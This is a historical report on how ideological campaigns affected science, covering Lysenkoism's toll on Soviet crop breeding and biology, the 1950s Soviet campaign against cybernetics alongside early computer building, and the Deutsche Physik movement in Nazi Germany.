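Meanwhile Pavel Luk'ianenko, the breeder who had attributed his rust-resistant wheat to Lysenko's school in 1948, kept crossing and selecting wheat in the Kuban, the grain region north of the Caucasus. He developed semi-dwarf wheats, whose short stems can carry heavy ears without falling over. They were an early Soviet counterpart to the varieties that made the "green revolution" in Mexico and India. The historian Mark Tauger describes this work in a chapter of *The Lysenko Controversy as a Global Phenomenon, Volume 1* (deJong-Lambert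 and Krementsov, 2017), whose editors conclude that the campaign against genetics was less complete than historians had thought. Luk'ianenko's best-known wheat, Bezostaya 1, reached farmers in 1959 and spread over millions of hectares in the Soviet Union and eastern Europe. From the 1940s on, breeders near Moscow, led by Nikolai Tsitsin and later G. D. Lapchenko, crossed wheat with a wild wheatgrass to improve grain quality (Sandukhadze, Mamedov and colleagues, 2021, *Scientific breeding of winter bread wheat in the Non-Chernozem zone of Russia*).

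Durum, the hard wheat used for pasta, did worse. *Development, results and prospects of the spring durum wheat breeding in Russia* says that Lysenko's theory made breeding less efficient in the 1950s. Of the 25 spring durum varieties in the 1954 state catalogue, 21 were simply selections from old peasant varieties, and the most widely grown were the same ones as in the 1930s. One station supplied most of the country's durum for 40 years. But officials also favoured soft wheat because it gave bigger harvests, and many breeding institutes closed, moved or lost their seed during the war, so nobody can say how much of the standstill Lysenko caused.

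### Hybrid maize

Hybrid maize is the best evidence that the ban harmed Soviet farmers, because breeders developed it by applying genetics. They self-pollinate maize plants for several generations until each line breeds true. Inbreeding weakens the plants, but crossing two such lines gives vigorous, uniform offspring. Much of that vigour disappears in the next generation, so farmers must buy new seed every year. Crossing two hybrids, known as the "four-way cross", made the seed cheap enough to sell.

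Henry Wallace, later vice president of the United States, sold the first few bushels of hybrid maize in 1924. Hybrids' share of Iowa maize rose from under 10 per cent in 1935 to well over 90 per cent four years later (Crow 1998, *90 years ago the beginning of hybrid maize*). Lysenko opposed inbreeding and recommended crosses between ordinary varieties, which give a smaller yield gain. The Soviet Union adopted hybrid seed on a large scale only after 1955, when Khrushchev's officials bought seed from Roswell Garst, an Iowa farmer.

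That is about 20 years behind Iowa, but Iowa led the world. The war had also delayed hybrids in much of Europe, where the United Nations food agency was testing varieties in 1947 and 1948. The Soviet Union was probably five to ten years behind Italy or France. A more exact figure isn't available because *The globalization of hybrid maize, 1921–70* (Byerlee, 2020) omits the Soviet Union from its estimates of how widely farmers adopted hybrids, for lack of reliable data. Byerlee also finds that where the technique became established abroad, scientists in the country's own institutions had usually led the work. The ban had removed many such scientists from Soviet institutions, which is a plausible cause of the delay.

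Khrushchev then lost part of the gain by ordering maize planted in regions too cold for it to ripen. He told Latvia's agriculture minister, Aleksandr Nikonov, "You do not love corn," and Nikonov soon lost his job.

### The famine claims

Lysenko did not cause the Soviet famines. During the famine of 1932–33 he was running a laboratory in Odessa. Vernalization wasted labour and seed, but other causes mattered far more. Stalin wanted to export grain to pay for heavy industry. By 1932 the state had forced 60 per cent of peasants onto collective farms, many peasants had killed their animals rather than hand them over, and there was a drought in the south. That July Stalin complained that the agriculture commissariat was expanding the sown area of every crop at once without improving cultivation. The farm crisis came before Lysenko's rise and helped cause it, as deJong-Lambert and Krementsov explain,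 because the government responded by spending heavily on new agricultural institutes.

The last Soviet mass famine, in 1946–47, followed a drought and a devastating war. It ended before the August 1948 session, so the ban itself caused no famine deaths in the Soviet Union.

Lysenko's ideas contributed to a famine in China. Soviet advisers taught his biology there from 1949. The geneticist C. C. Li, then teaching in Beijing, recalled in the Maize Genetics Cooperation Newsletter (2013) that the advisers ordered farmers to plant cotton densely, although Chinese breeders knew that the bushy plants needed about two feet between them. The results were poor. China officially rehabilitated genetics in 1956, but Lysenko's farming methods persisted. In 1958, at the start of the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong made close planting and deep ploughing national policy, and many fields of crowded seedlings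 failed.

Estimates of deaths in the famine that followed range from about 15 million to 45 million. The economists Wei Li and Dennis Tao Yang estimated in 2005 that the government's diversion of labour and other resources from farms to industry caused a third of the fall in grain output, and that its excessive seizures of grain, which left farm workers too hungry to work well, caused more than a quarter. Their figures leave less than two-fifths of the fall for everything else, including bad weather, disorder in the new communes and the planting rules. Officials also reported enormous fictitious harvests, and the state based its grain seizures on those reports. Close planting made the reports easier to believe, and may have done more harm that way than by killing seedlings.

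### How much weight historians give the doctrine

David Joravsky's *The Lysenko Affair* (1970) treats Lysenko largely as a product of the farm crisis. Officials had forced the peasants onto collective farms and then wanted cheap remedies for the crisis that followed, which Lysenko supplied. According to Young, Loren Graham's chapter on Soviet genetics, written before Joravsky's book appeared, reaches similar conclusions. On this view, removing Lysenko in 1935 would have made rather little difference to Soviet harvests.

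Zhores Medvedev and Valery Soyfer put far more weight than Joravsky and Graham on the damage Lysenko did. Medvedev goes through Lysenko's recommendations one by one, including planting potatoes in summer, sowing winter wheat in Siberia, and crossing dairy herds with Jersey bulls. Medvedev and Soyfer were both biologists who had worked in the Soviet system, and both suffered for writing about it. Medvedev's book circulated underground, and after it appeared in English the state confined him in a psychiatric hospital and later exiled him while he was visiting London, as Harper recounts. The two men had seen the losses in laboratories and on farms up close, whereas Joravsky and Graham were asking why the state had backed Lysenko. The four disagree less than they seem to, because Lysenko's potato schemes could have ruined the farms that tried them even if collectivisation was to blame for the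 state of Soviet agriculture. None of them estimated what harvests would have been if the state had left genetics alone and everything else had stayed the same.

### Papers, prizes and teaching in biology

Nobel Prizes are easy to count and a poor measure of the ban's effect. Soviet physicists and chemists won several between 1956 and 1978, but no Soviet scientist ever won the prize for physiology or medicine. That gap opened decades before the ban, since the last Russian winners of that prize were Ivan Pavlov in 1904 and Ilya Mechnikov in 1908.

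Counts of papers have a different weakness, since sorting Soviet papers on bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria, by their vocabulary would misclassify sound work. Bacteriophages became a basic tool of molecular biology in the West after the Second World War. Soviet doctors kept using them mainly to treat infections, and some followers of Lysenko described them as a stage in the life of the bacterium. Myelnikov's *Creature features* (2020) shows that many Soviet microbiologists doubted this but had to phrase their criticism in approved language to get published. There appears to be no year-by-year comparison of Soviet genetics papers or citations with those of a matched country, so the effect on publications has no controlled estimate either.

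Histories of single disciplines are more informative. A chapter on Soviet biology, *Emergence of Molecular Biology*, reports that Sergei Gershenzon, Sos Alikhanian and V. L. Ryzhkov kept studying the heredity of bacteria or viruses through the 1950s, in institutes ranging from zoology to antibiotics. The main centre, the Academy's Institute of Microbiology, took little part. Its director from 1949, Aleksandr Imshenetskii, believed that the environment could directly change what bacteria inherit, and in 1956 Ryzhkov publicly rebuked him for ignoring foreign results. Research on bacterial heredity reached a proper scale only after 1966, when the microbiologist N. D. Ierusalimskii became director of another institute, at the Pushchino research complex.

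Lysenko may not have been the only cause of that delay of about ten years, because microbiologists elsewhere had also held on to the idea that acquired traits are inherited. In the West the evidence against it in bacteria built up from 1943 but became conclusive only in the mid-1950s, and a few British workers were still resisting it later in the decade. Lysenko himself criticised Soviet microbiologists for being too Lamarckian. The chapter concludes that at least part of the resistance to molecular biology came from the traditions of microbiology itself, which the ban protected by making them dangerous to challenge.

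Biochemists fared better. Vladimir Engel'gardt, who took over the Academy's biology division in 1956, worked openly to bring back genetics and build up molecular biology. In 1967 Aleksandr Baev and colleagues worked out the complete sequence of a transfer RNA, one of the small molecules that carry amino acids to where the cell builds proteins. The American Robert Holley had published the first such sequence in 1965. In 1979 a Moscow group under the chemist Yuri Ovchinnikov determined the structure of bacteriorhodopsin, a light-driven protein pump, at about the same time as a leading American laboratory. In these areas, at least, the best Soviet laboratories were within a couple of years of the world's leaders.

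The wider profession was far behind them. Young, who met former biologists in Moscow in 1971, reports that the gap in genetics textbooks went back to 1938, ten years before the ban, and that generations of medical students learned no genetics. Doctors who had qualified in 1960 were still practising in the 1990s. The one article that got through was James Watson and Francis Crick's paper on DNA, in a Soviet volume on nucleotide chemistry that sold out at once.

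Some losses do not appear in farm or publication statistics. In the 1930s the Moscow geneticist Aleksandr Serebrovsky worked out how to control insect pests by releasing insects with rearranged chromosomes, whose offspring would often die. *Lysenko and the Screwworm Fly* reports that his proposal got no hearing in the turmoil of those years, and that others used the same principle decades later. If his proposal had been taken up, Soviet farms might have had the method first.

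### Biopreparat

In April 1974 the party and the government ordered a rapid expansion of molecular biology and molecular genetics. Ovchinnikov had helped persuade the leadership that the new genetics had military uses. At about the same time, the state set up Biopreparat, nominally a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, to develop biological weapons in secret, although the Soviet Union had signed the treaty banning them in 1972. Biopreparat eventually employed tens of thousands of people. One of its main centres was the virus institute at Koltsovo, a settlement near Novosibirsk named after the geneticist Nikolai Kol'tsov.

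By the late 1980s, scientists in the Soviet biological weapons program were engineering bacteria to resist several antibiotics. Much of what outsiders know comes from two senior officials who left for the West, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992, and historians still argue about how much of the research ever became a usable weapon. Even on a cautious reading, the Soviet Union had a working capability in genetic engineering about 25 years after Lysenko's fall. It got there by buying foreign equipment, reading foreign journals and spending without much limit, but little of that money went to hospitals or seed stations.

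### How many years

The ban's effect on grain yields can be roughly estimated. Suppose that without the ban better varieties would have raised yields by 1 per cent a year, a respectable pace for wheat breeding in rich countries, and that the ban halved this gain from 1948 to 1964. Yields in 1964 would then have been about 8 per cent below what they could have been. Soviet yields doubled between the early 1950s and the late 1970s, which is nearly 3 per cent a year, so the loss would equal about three years of growth. If the ban had stopped all progress in varieties, the loss would have been about six years of growth. If Ol'ga Elina is right that breeders carried on with fairly little disruption, there was almost no loss.

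The delay in grain farming, measured in 1964, was probably between zero and six years, with five to ten for hybrid maize and possibly more for durum. Lysenko's farming advice did further damage, but nobody has a national figure for it. A 50-year delay is not believable for grain, because at that rate of growth Soviet farms without Lysenko would have harvested about 4 tonnes per hectare in the early 1960s, nearly three times what Canadian farms got from similar land.

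The delay in biology was longer. If genetics research stopped from 1948 to 1956 and then ran at half speed until 1964, the field lost 12 years. Human genetics, which the state destroyed in 1937, lost 23 years on the same assumptions. Half speed is a guess, and the calculation leaves out the people who died, so a fair range for the delay in 1964 is 10 to 25 years. By about 1980 the gap had narrowed to perhaps two or three years in the best biochemical laboratories, but it was probably still more than ten in medical genetics and the agricultural colleges.

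## Archival evidence: the Soviet campaign against cybernetics

Soviet writers denounced cybernetics as a bourgeois pseudo-science, as Lysenko had denounced genetics. Their campaign did far less damage to laboratories than his, though popular histories often treat the two cases together. Stalin edited Lysenko's speech himself, but Peters (2012), in *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics*, knows of no direct evidence that he took part in the attacks on cybernetics. The field was also only two years old in 1950, so it had no Soviet institutes for officials to close. The critics mainly stopped people from comparing machines with brains and societies, while the government secretly paid for computers.

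### The press campaign

Wiener argued that automatic devices, living bodies and societies all regulate themselves by feedback, measuring an error and correcting for it. He and his followers also compared the brain to a digital computer. Soviet critics objected to these comparisons much more than to the machines.

A January 1950 cover of *Time* prompted Boris Agapov's article that May. The cover showed an American computer in military uniform beside the words "Can Man Build a Superman?", and Gerovitch, writing in Nautilus, concludes that Agapov knew nothing about cybernetics beyond that issue. Agapov mocked American hopes of replacing workers and soldiers with obedient robots, as well as businessmen who wanted to use computers to process economic information. Soviet research libraries then withdrew Wiener's book from general use. Apparently only secret military libraries kept copies.

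The psychologist Mikhail Iaroshevskii followed with an essay in a 1951 collection, *Against the Philosophizing Henchmen of American and English Imperialism*, and a 1952 newspaper article, "Cybernetics – a 'Science' of Obscurantists". He had not read Wiener either. Other titles included "Cybernetics – an American Pseudoscience" and "The Science of Modern Slaveholders". In 1953 the journal *Problems of Philosophy* printed "Whom Does Cybernetics Serve?", signed "Materialist". Stalin died that March, but the 1954 edition of a standard philosophical dictionary still defined cybernetics as a reactionary pseudo-science.

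The critics made four main charges. They called cybernetics "mechanistic" because it supposedly reduced life and society to mechanical processes. They called it "idealistic" because it treated information as real but not material, whereas Soviet philosophy held that everything real is material. Mechanism and idealism were opposite errors in Soviet philosophy, so the critics were accusing Wiener of straying from official doctrine in both directions. They also called cybernetics "reactionary" because capitalists would use it to replace class-conscious workers with machines. Finally, they called it "imperialistic" because it helped Western armies build remotely controlled weapons, although Wiener had refused to do military research after Hiroshima.

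In an article summarised on his *History of Cybernetics* page, Gerovitch explains the campaign as Cold War propaganda that kept itself going, rather than something the party planned, as historians have usually assumed. Journalists needed anti-American material, and each critic repeated and enlarged the previous critic's charges. Alexander Sergeev (2023), in *T-invariant*, thinks Iaroshevskii probably believed what he wrote, since he had earlier left Moscow for Tajikistan rather than inform on his teacher. Peters quotes the information theorist Ilia Novik, who remembered other critics attacking cybernetics with "indifference and even fatigue".

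### The secret machines

Soviet mathematicians knew about Western computers from the start. In 1946 their main journal devoted a double issue to calculating machinery, and in 1949 it printed a full outline of the stored-program computer, which keeps its instructions in memory alongside its data. In October 1947 Lavrent'ev told the Academy of Sciences that the country risked falling behind in what he called "machine mathematics" and proposed a special institute. The Academy opened one in Moscow in 1948.

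That institute did suffer from ideology, but from a different campaign, the party's hunt between 1947 and 1953 for "cosmopolitans", people it accused of admiring the West, many of them Jewish. *On the History of ITMiVT* (Krayneva, 2023) prints two documents that show how the hunt reached the computing institute. The state security minister, Viktor Abakumov, complained about its staff, and officials noted that the head of its experimental computing laboratory was a rabbi's son and that the deputy director came from a family of traders. In 1949 an Academy commission found a different fault. The acting director, Nikolai Bruevich, preferred analogue machines, which represent numbers by physical quantities such as voltages, and had put off building an electronic digital one. Only 3 of his 35 researchers held senior posts.

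Lavrent'ev replaced Bruevich in 1950, and several of the people on the officials' list had to leave. The deputy director, Natan Kobrinskii, went to teach in Penza. Izrail' Akushskii, the rabbi's son, took an engineering job in the steel industry. He later helped design the modular computers that Shilov, in *The Development of Computing in the USSR in Comparison with the USA*, counts among the Soviet machines with no foreign equivalent. Through the hunt, the institute lost some able people but gained a director who wanted digital computers. Krayneva and Shilov (2024), in *On the Creation of the First Computers in the USSR*, suspect that the hunt also helped to stall a 1948 plan for a digital machine by the engineers Isaak Bruk and Bashir Rameev. The government ordered its large machines in January 1950, so any resulting delay was probably little more than a year.

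Small teams built the earliest Soviet computers. Sergei Lebedev led 12 designers and 15 technicians in Kiev, and their MESM, completed in December 1951, was the first working stored-program computer in continental Europe. Cambridge University's EDSAC ran its first programs in May 1949, so the Soviet Union was about two and a half years behind Britain. Bruk's M-1 followed in Moscow early in 1952. Nine people built it half-officially, almost as Bruk's hobby. He recalled that it did 15 to 20 operations a second.

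The decree of January 1950 put two much larger teams in competition. Lavrent'ev and Lebedev were responsible for the Academy's machine, the BESM, and the machine-building ministry's Special Design Bureau 245 built the STRELA. Stalin asked for the decree to name the people responsible for each project. The whole Academy institute had employed 60 people in 1948, and by April 1952 Lebedev's laboratory alone had nearly 150, in a new building. The STRELA was ready in 1953 and won the contest for serial production, but only seven were built. The BESM was the better design. Officials who compared Soviet and American machines in 1958 found it practically equal to IBM's 704, at about 8,000 operations a second.

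Weapons designers were the first to get the early Soviet computers. In 1952 and 1953, mathematicians made long trips from Moscow to Kiev to run nuclear weapons and missile calculations on the MESM. Atomic scientists were the first users of the M-1, and one STRELA went to a division of applied mathematics that served the bomb and missile programmes. Anti-missile designers used another STRELA to calculate how likely a fragmentation warhead was to destroy its target. Sergei Sobolev, the chief mathematician of the nuclear weapons programme, rented machine time, commissioned new computers and obtained vacuum tubes when hardly anyone else could. The weapons programme protected computing from the ideologists much as it protected nuclear physics.

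### Computing without cybernetics

Soviet scientists had orders to "overtake and surpass" Western science and also to "criticize and destroy" its ideology. Gerovitch argues that computer specialists reconciled the two by separating computing from cybernetics. They did not contest the criticism of cybernetics' philosophy, and they described the computer as a fast calculator with no political content. The mathematician Aleksandr Aleksandrov made a general version of this argument in a popular science magazine in 1951 and 1952. He held that a theory's objective content does not depend on the social system, and that only its philosophical interpretation can be bourgeois or socialist.

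The critics accepted the separation of computers from cybernetics. In the same articles that condemned cybernetics, they called the computer a real technical achievement and looked forward to Soviet machines that would free people from tedious calculation. Lebedev and the mathematician Mstislav Keldysh kept to this distinction even in a secret 1952 report, calling comparisons between computers and the human brain "totally absurd". They may have believed this, but they were also asking party officials for money.

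Specialists had to choose their words carefully. In 1951 a colleague advised Lebedev to avoid the term "logical operations" because logic was considered the philosophers' subject. Writers replaced "memory" with "storage" and "information" with "data". The editor who published Claude Shannon's "Mathematical Theory of Communication", the founding paper of information theory, renamed it "The Statistical Theory of Electrical Signal Transmission" and wrote a preface that attacked Wiener and praised Shannon's results. This approach worked well for technical literature. Most Western computer books that the Soviets translated came out in Russian within two years, while Wiener's *Cybernetics* took ten.

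According to Gerovitch, the specialists gained this safety by giving up most of what a computer could be used for. A calculator suited mathematical physics, but modelling a living organism, a market or a society would have revived the forbidden comparisons, so they played down the computer's value to biology, sociology and economics. Some engineers regretted this. At a discussion in Bruk's institute in 1954, Mikhail Kartsev said that he was less interested in military uses than in wider ones, and Nikolai Matiukhin proposed using computers for economic planning, as American firms already used them for business. Both men ended up designing military computers. Bruk's laboratory began work on a machine for economic planning only in the late 1950s.

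It is hard to tell how much of this loss came from ideology, because the military would have taken the machine time anyway. In February 1955 the government set up an ostensibly civilian computation centre at the Academy, with one STRELA and one BESM. An Academy commission recommended that at least a fifth of the time go to unclassified science, but its members were all defence researchers and mostly ignored the recommendation. They also fought each other over machine time. In December 1955 Keldysh protested that 140 hours that month were too few for his division. Lists of problems to be run reportedly went to the head of the government every week for approval. The cosmonaut Georgii Grechko, who used the BESM in those years, remembered that bomb designers had it by day and rocket designers by night, with perhaps five minutes left for theoretical astronomy.

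These quarrels took place after the campaign had ended. Even if nobody had attacked Wiener, a biologist or economist in 1955 would have had little chance of using a computer. Sergeev thinks the attacks did not affect particular technical projects but slowed serious thinking about what computers might become, and left the field to engineers who solved technical problems well but had no broad view of the industry. This is plausible and fits what Kartsev and Matiukhin said in 1954, but counting machines or papers could not confirm it.

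### Counting the gap

The best-known measure of the Soviet lag in computing is Lavrent'ev's September 1950 estimate of 10 to 15 years, which he wanted his institute to close within five. In August 1951 he complained to the Central Committee that a newspaper article would give foreigners the wrong impression that Soviet computing was about ten years behind American computing. His estimate is poor evidence of the actual lag, because he used it to spur on his staff and eleven months later objected to publicity that suggested a similar figure.

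Secret reports contain better figures, though their authors did not all count the same things.

| Date | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1952 | 11 large machines working, 10 under construction | 3 large machines under construction |
| April 1953 | 20 working | 2 in trial use |
| End of 1954 | 2,319 of various types | 10 |
| March 1955 | 2,284, including 60 large and 110 medium-sized | 4 |
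| 1957 | about 5,000, including 1,200 programmable | 41, including 22 programmable |
| 1967 | nearly 30,000 | slightly over 1,000 |

*Electronic digital computers, from Soviet reports that were secret at the time.*

A graph prepared for the Soviet leadership shows 2,319 American machines and 10 Soviet ones at the end of 1954, a ratio of more than 200 to 1. Dmitrii Panov, deputy director of the Academy's computing institute, sent the Central Committee a similar American figure in March 1955, but he also sorted the machines by size. More than nine-tenths of the American ones were small. Many were probably punched-card electronic calculators, because these made up 3,800 of the 5,000 American machines in the count for 1957. Panov's figures for large and medium-sized machines alone give a ratio of about 40 to 1. That is still an enormous gap, but the 2,319 figure exaggerates the American lead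 in the kind of computer that Lebedev was building.

The same table can be used to estimate the Soviet lag in years. The Soviet Union had 22 programmable machines working in 1957, about as many as its own experts had counted in America in the spring of 1953, so it was four or five years behind, or more if the 1953 count missed some. In 1967 it had slightly over 1,000 computers, while the Americans had 1,200 programmable ones in 1957, so by this measure the lag had grown to about ten years. Over the same decade, however, the ratio of American to Soviet computers fell from about 55 to 1 to about 30 to 1, which suggests that the Soviet Union was catching up. Neither measure allows for quality, and many of the Soviet machines of 1967 were outdated.

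### Whether the campaign held up production

Some Russian writers say that the campaign against cybernetics practically stopped computer production between 1950 and 1955, and that recognizing cybernetics as a science then greatly helped the industry. The dates loosely fit this account. The Soviet Union had 10 computers at the end of 1954, and the Penza factory that led the industry raised its total output about sixfold between 1953 and 1958.

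Most of the evidence supports Gerovitch instead. The government began both of its large projects four months before Agapov's article, and enlarged them during the worst years of the campaign. In April 1953 Design Bureau 245 secretly reviewed the state of the industry. The bureau was dissatisfied, but it blamed the small scale of construction and too little research and factory capacity. It was writing a month after Stalin's death and may not have dared to blame the party press, so its silence about the campaign proves little.

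*On Achievements and Contradictions in the Development of Computer Technology in the USSR* (Bodrova and Kalinov, 2024) reproduces reports that officials sent to the Central Committee in 1958. These officials had less reason for caution, since Khrushchev had denounced Stalin two years earlier. They complained of too few trained engineers, weak laboratories, quarrelling agencies and factories stuck in years of reconstruction, but did not list the campaign against cybernetics. The lag in years also grew after 1957, when the denunciations of cybernetics had stopped.

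The campaign could still have reduced production by weakening demand. American business bought most of the small machines that dominate the 1955 count, and Agapov had ridiculed this use of computers. But Soviet industry had other reasons not to buy. According to Shilov, its managers thought they could make up for a lack of machines by hiring more people with desk calculators. Their punched-card equipment was also far behind before anyone attacked Wiener. The new Soviet tabulator that *Pravda* celebrated in November 1953 could not multiply or divide, and Western firms had built better ones 15 to 20 years earlier.

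The campaign caused almost no delay in bomb and missile calculations. A reasonable upper limit for the delay to computing in economics and biology is five years, about as long as the campaign lasted. The actual delay was probably shorter because those fields would have had very little machine time anyway, and biology was already under Lysenko's control.

### The rehabilitation of 1955

The campaign ended because weapons builders wanted it to. According to Cosmonaut's *Soviet Cybernetics* (2022), the military engineer Anatolii Kitov represented the defence ministry at Design Bureau 245 in the early 1950s. In 1952 he defended the country's first dissertation on programming, about missile calculations. The same year he got permission to read Wiener's book in the bureau's closed library, decided that it was sound science, and wrote an article defending it, which he could not publish for three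 years.

In the meantime Kitov and the mathematician Aleksei Lyapunov, who taught programming at Moscow State University, lectured on cybernetics at research institutes. Kitov also wrote a favourable report on Western computing for the defence ministry in 1953, and the ministry set up three military computation centres as a result. His article, "The Main Features of Cybernetics", written with Sobolev and Lyapunov, finally appeared in August 1955 in *Problems of Philosophy*, the journal that had printed "Materialist" two years earlier. The three men defended cybernetics by its practical results and made little effort to reconcile it with Marxist philosophy. Few philosophers were in a position to contradict Sobolev, the chief mathematician of the bomb programme.

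Wiener's book came out in Russian in 1958, and he visited the Soviet Union in June 1960. The party's 1961 programme named cybernetics among the sciences that would help build communism, and newspapers began to call computers "machines of communism". Scientists in other fields that Stalin's ideologists had attacked now borrowed the word for protection. Geneticists worked on "biological cybernetics", and economists who used mathematics called their subject "economic cybernetics". *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak* (Gerovitch, 2002) describes a reform movement whose followers hoped the precise language of computing would replace political slogans in science and government.

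Some Soviet scientists proposed a computer network that would connect every enterprise in the country and plan the economy in real time. Kobrinskii, who had lost his post in the campaign against "cosmopolitans," led the first working commission on the idea in 1963. American officials took such plans seriously. In October 1962 Arthur Schlesinger, an assistant to President Kennedy, warned that by 1970 the Soviet Union might have a radically new production technology run by self-teaching computers, and the administration appointed a panel to study the threat.

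The Soviet Union never built the network. The ministries guarded their own data and power, and in the 1970s they installed separate, incompatible information systems. Gerovitch reports in *Nautilus* that the number of documents circulating in the economy rose from about 4 billion a year in the early 1970s to about 800 billion in the mid-1980s. Even if that is a considerable overestimate, the machines had added to the paperwork. By then cybernetics was, in his view, little more than a fashionable vocabulary, while the Americans had largely dropped the word and had built computer networks.

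### Why the lag lasted

In 1958 Iurii Maksarev, who chaired the state committee for science and technology, reported to the Central Committee that Soviet output of computing equipment in 1957 was about 10 per cent of American output. Six Soviet factories with about 18,000 workers made all of it, while the United States had 85 to 90 factories with up to 100,000 workers. Soviet designers had developed a dozen digital computers since 1950, but only one, the Ural, was in serial production. It did 100 operations a second, while comparable American machines did between 2,000 and 20,000. The leaders of the Academy of Sciences reported the same year that the country's supply of computers put it on a level with "weakly developed countries".

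Weak electronics explain a good part of this. Physicists in Leningrad had made transistors in the late 1940s, but in 1957 Soviet factories produced about 3 million and American factories about 26 million. Soviet transistors were so unreliable that the authorities had banned them from military equipment, and attempts to build a computer entirely from transistors had failed by 1958. Four bodies were supposed to coordinate semiconductor research. The industry made 31 Ural computers in 1957. In October 1958 the government ordered 300 general-purpose and 500 specialised computers for 1959–60, along with six new factories.

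Secrecy also held the industry back, partly by hampering teaching. In 1949 Fedor Maiorov, who headed a university department of computing machines, submitted what would have been the first Soviet textbook on electronic computers. He had used only published sources, but the censors held it up for two years, and the party then allowed it to be published only as a classified book. Panov argued in December 1954 that hiding Soviet computers was like claiming that the country had no railways. The government first acknowledged its computers at a conference in West Germany in October 1955. When Iaroshevskii, who had changed his mind about cybernetics, wrote that Soviet computers were better than American ones, a military prosecutor had him brought from Tajikistan to Moscow on suspicion of revealing state secrets. He explained that he knew nothing about the machines and had written out of patriotism.

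Rival agencies used secrecy against each other. The machine-building ministry persuaded the party to keep the BESM out of the press, arguing that the Academy had no right to declassify its own computer. An Academy engineer complained in 1955, "We know more about foreign scientific research than about the domestic one." No single body coordinated the field until 1966 (Bodrova, Kalinov and Efremenko, *State Policy in the Field of Computer Technology Development in the 1950s*, 2023). In 1967 Kitov, by then a colonel, told the party leader Leonid Brezhnev that several ministries still made computers in hidden competition, and that factories delivered them without adequate software.

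Western governments added to the difficulties by restricting computer exports to communist countries. Cappiello (2010) argues in *Minding the Gap* that Soviet technology policy in the 1960s responded to changes in these controls.

The decision to copy IBM came late in this history. *The Decree of the Council of Ministers of the USSR of December 30, 1967* (Bodrova, Kalinov and Krasivskaya, 2025) treats that decree as a turning point in Soviet computing. Over the next few years the government and its allies in eastern Europe settled on a joint family of machines modelled on IBM's System/360, which IBM had announced in 1964, and the first of them appeared in the early 1970s. There was a good argument for copying: a compatible Soviet machine could run the vast amount of software IBM's customers had written, which would address Kitov's complaint. But copying also meant a delay, because engineers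 could not copy a machine until IBM had designed it. The Soviet Union's own lines of development also lost support.

Many Russian writers date the decline of Soviet computing from this decision. Shilov thinks they exaggerate the earlier successes, which they know largely from the designers' own recollections. Even the fullest account by a participant, Malinovsky's *Pioneers of Soviet Computing* (2010), is partly a memoir. By Kitov's figures, the Soviet Union had about one computer for every thirty American ones in the year of the decree, before any copy existed, which supports Shilov's view. Shilov also remembers a leading Soviet researcher telling a meeting on military computing in about 1979, as good news, that "the rate of our lagging behind the US has stabilized". Copying may therefore have prolonged the lag rather than caused it.

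## Archival evidence: Deutsche Physik and the German uranium project

Nazi Germany never banned relativity or quantum theory, and the physicists who led its wartime uranium project used modern theory throughout. Deutsche Physik consisted of Lenard, Stark, a few dozen followers and some allies in the Nazi Party. It did real damage in Munich and a few other places, but the archives point to other reasons for Germany's failure to build an atomic bomb, which many people attribute to a ban on "Jewish physics".

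### What Lenard and Stark claimed

Lenard and Stark were experimenters who could not follow the mathematics of the new physics, and each had a grievance. Ball's *How 2 Pro-Nazi Nobelists Attacked Einstein's "Jewish Science"* traces Lenard's grievance to 1905, when Einstein explained his measurements of the electrons that ultraviolet light knocks out of metals. Einstein later won a Nobel Prize for this, and Lenard felt robbed. Stark resigned his professorship at Würzburg in 1922 after colleagues objected to a student's thesis on porcelain. He put his Nobel money into a porcelain business, which failed, and then could not get another professorship. He blamed a "Jewish and pro-Semitic circle" around Max Planck, the founder of quantum theory, and Arnold Sommerfeld, the Munich theorist, neither of whom was Jewish.

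Stark (1934), in *Respect for Facts and Aptitude for Exact Observation*, argued that science is as national as art. He claimed that Germans observe things as they are, while Jews turn to theory, suppress facts that don't fit and advertise the result in newspapers. Heinrich Hertz, who discovered electromagnetic waves, had Jewish ancestry on his father's side, so Stark credited the discovery to his German mother. Explaining exceptions this way meant that no discovery could count against his claim. Lenard (1936), in *Excerpt from German Physics*, the introduction to his textbook, complained of an "all-corrupting foreign spirit permeating physics and mathematics".

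Neither Lenard nor Stark had a theory that could replace quantum mechanics in calculations. Physicists even needed quantum theory to explain the splitting of spectral lines in an electric field, the effect that had won Stark his Nobel Prize. Lysenko had at least promised Stalin bigger harvests, but Deutsche Physik offered the army and industry nothing they could use.

### Stark in office

In *A big day for science*, an article of May 1933 reprinted in 1996, Lenard welcomed Stark's appointment as president of the national standards institute as a break with "Einsteinian thinking in physics". That September, Max von Laue, the outgoing chairman of the German Physical Society, opened the physicists' annual meeting in Würzburg with the story of how the Church condemned Galileo, and the audience understood the comparison. Stark then told the meeting that his institute would become the central authority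 for German physics. He also wanted control of the journals. The society chose an industrial physicist, Karl Mey, as its next president. According to Hoffmann and Walker, Laue also kept Stark out of the Prussian Academy of Sciences, and nobody disciplined him for that or for the speech.

Stark did more harm at the German Research Foundation, the main source of grants, which he ran from 1934. He cut off money for theoretical physics. But he had allied himself with party rivals of Bernhard Rust, the education minister, who passed him over in 1936 for the presidency of the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, which ran the leading research institutes outside the universities. Stark lost control of the foundation that November, after spending its funds on a scheme to extract gold from the moors of southern Germany, and grants for theoretical physics resumed. Walker finds that Stark's policies otherwise differed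 little from his successors'. Both he and they paid for some basic research and favoured applied work, much of it military.

### The dispute over Sommerfeld's chair

Sommerfeld's institute in Munich was Germany's main school of theoretical physics. By the late 1920s his former pupils held about a third of the theoretical physics chairs in German-speaking countries. He was due to retire in 1935 and wanted Heisenberg, his most famous pupil, to succeed him.

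In December 1935 Stark gave a speech in Heidelberg in which he called Heisenberg "spirit of Einstein's spirit". Heisenberg replied in the party newspaper and took his case to Rudolf Mentzel, Rust's deputy, who advised him to find out what other professors thought. Heisenberg and two well-known experimenters drafted a letter asking for the attacks to stop, for the sake of Germany's reputation abroad. They sent it to 75 professors of physics, and nearly all of them signed, which showed the ministry that the profession had not split over Deutsche Physik.

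The ministry offered Heisenberg the chair in March 1937, and he asked to put off the move until August. On 15 July the SS weekly *Das Schwarze Korps* published its "White Jew" article, which also called him the "Ossietzky of physics", after Carl von Ossietzky, a pacifist the regime had put in a concentration camp. The paper said such people must disappear like the Jews themselves.

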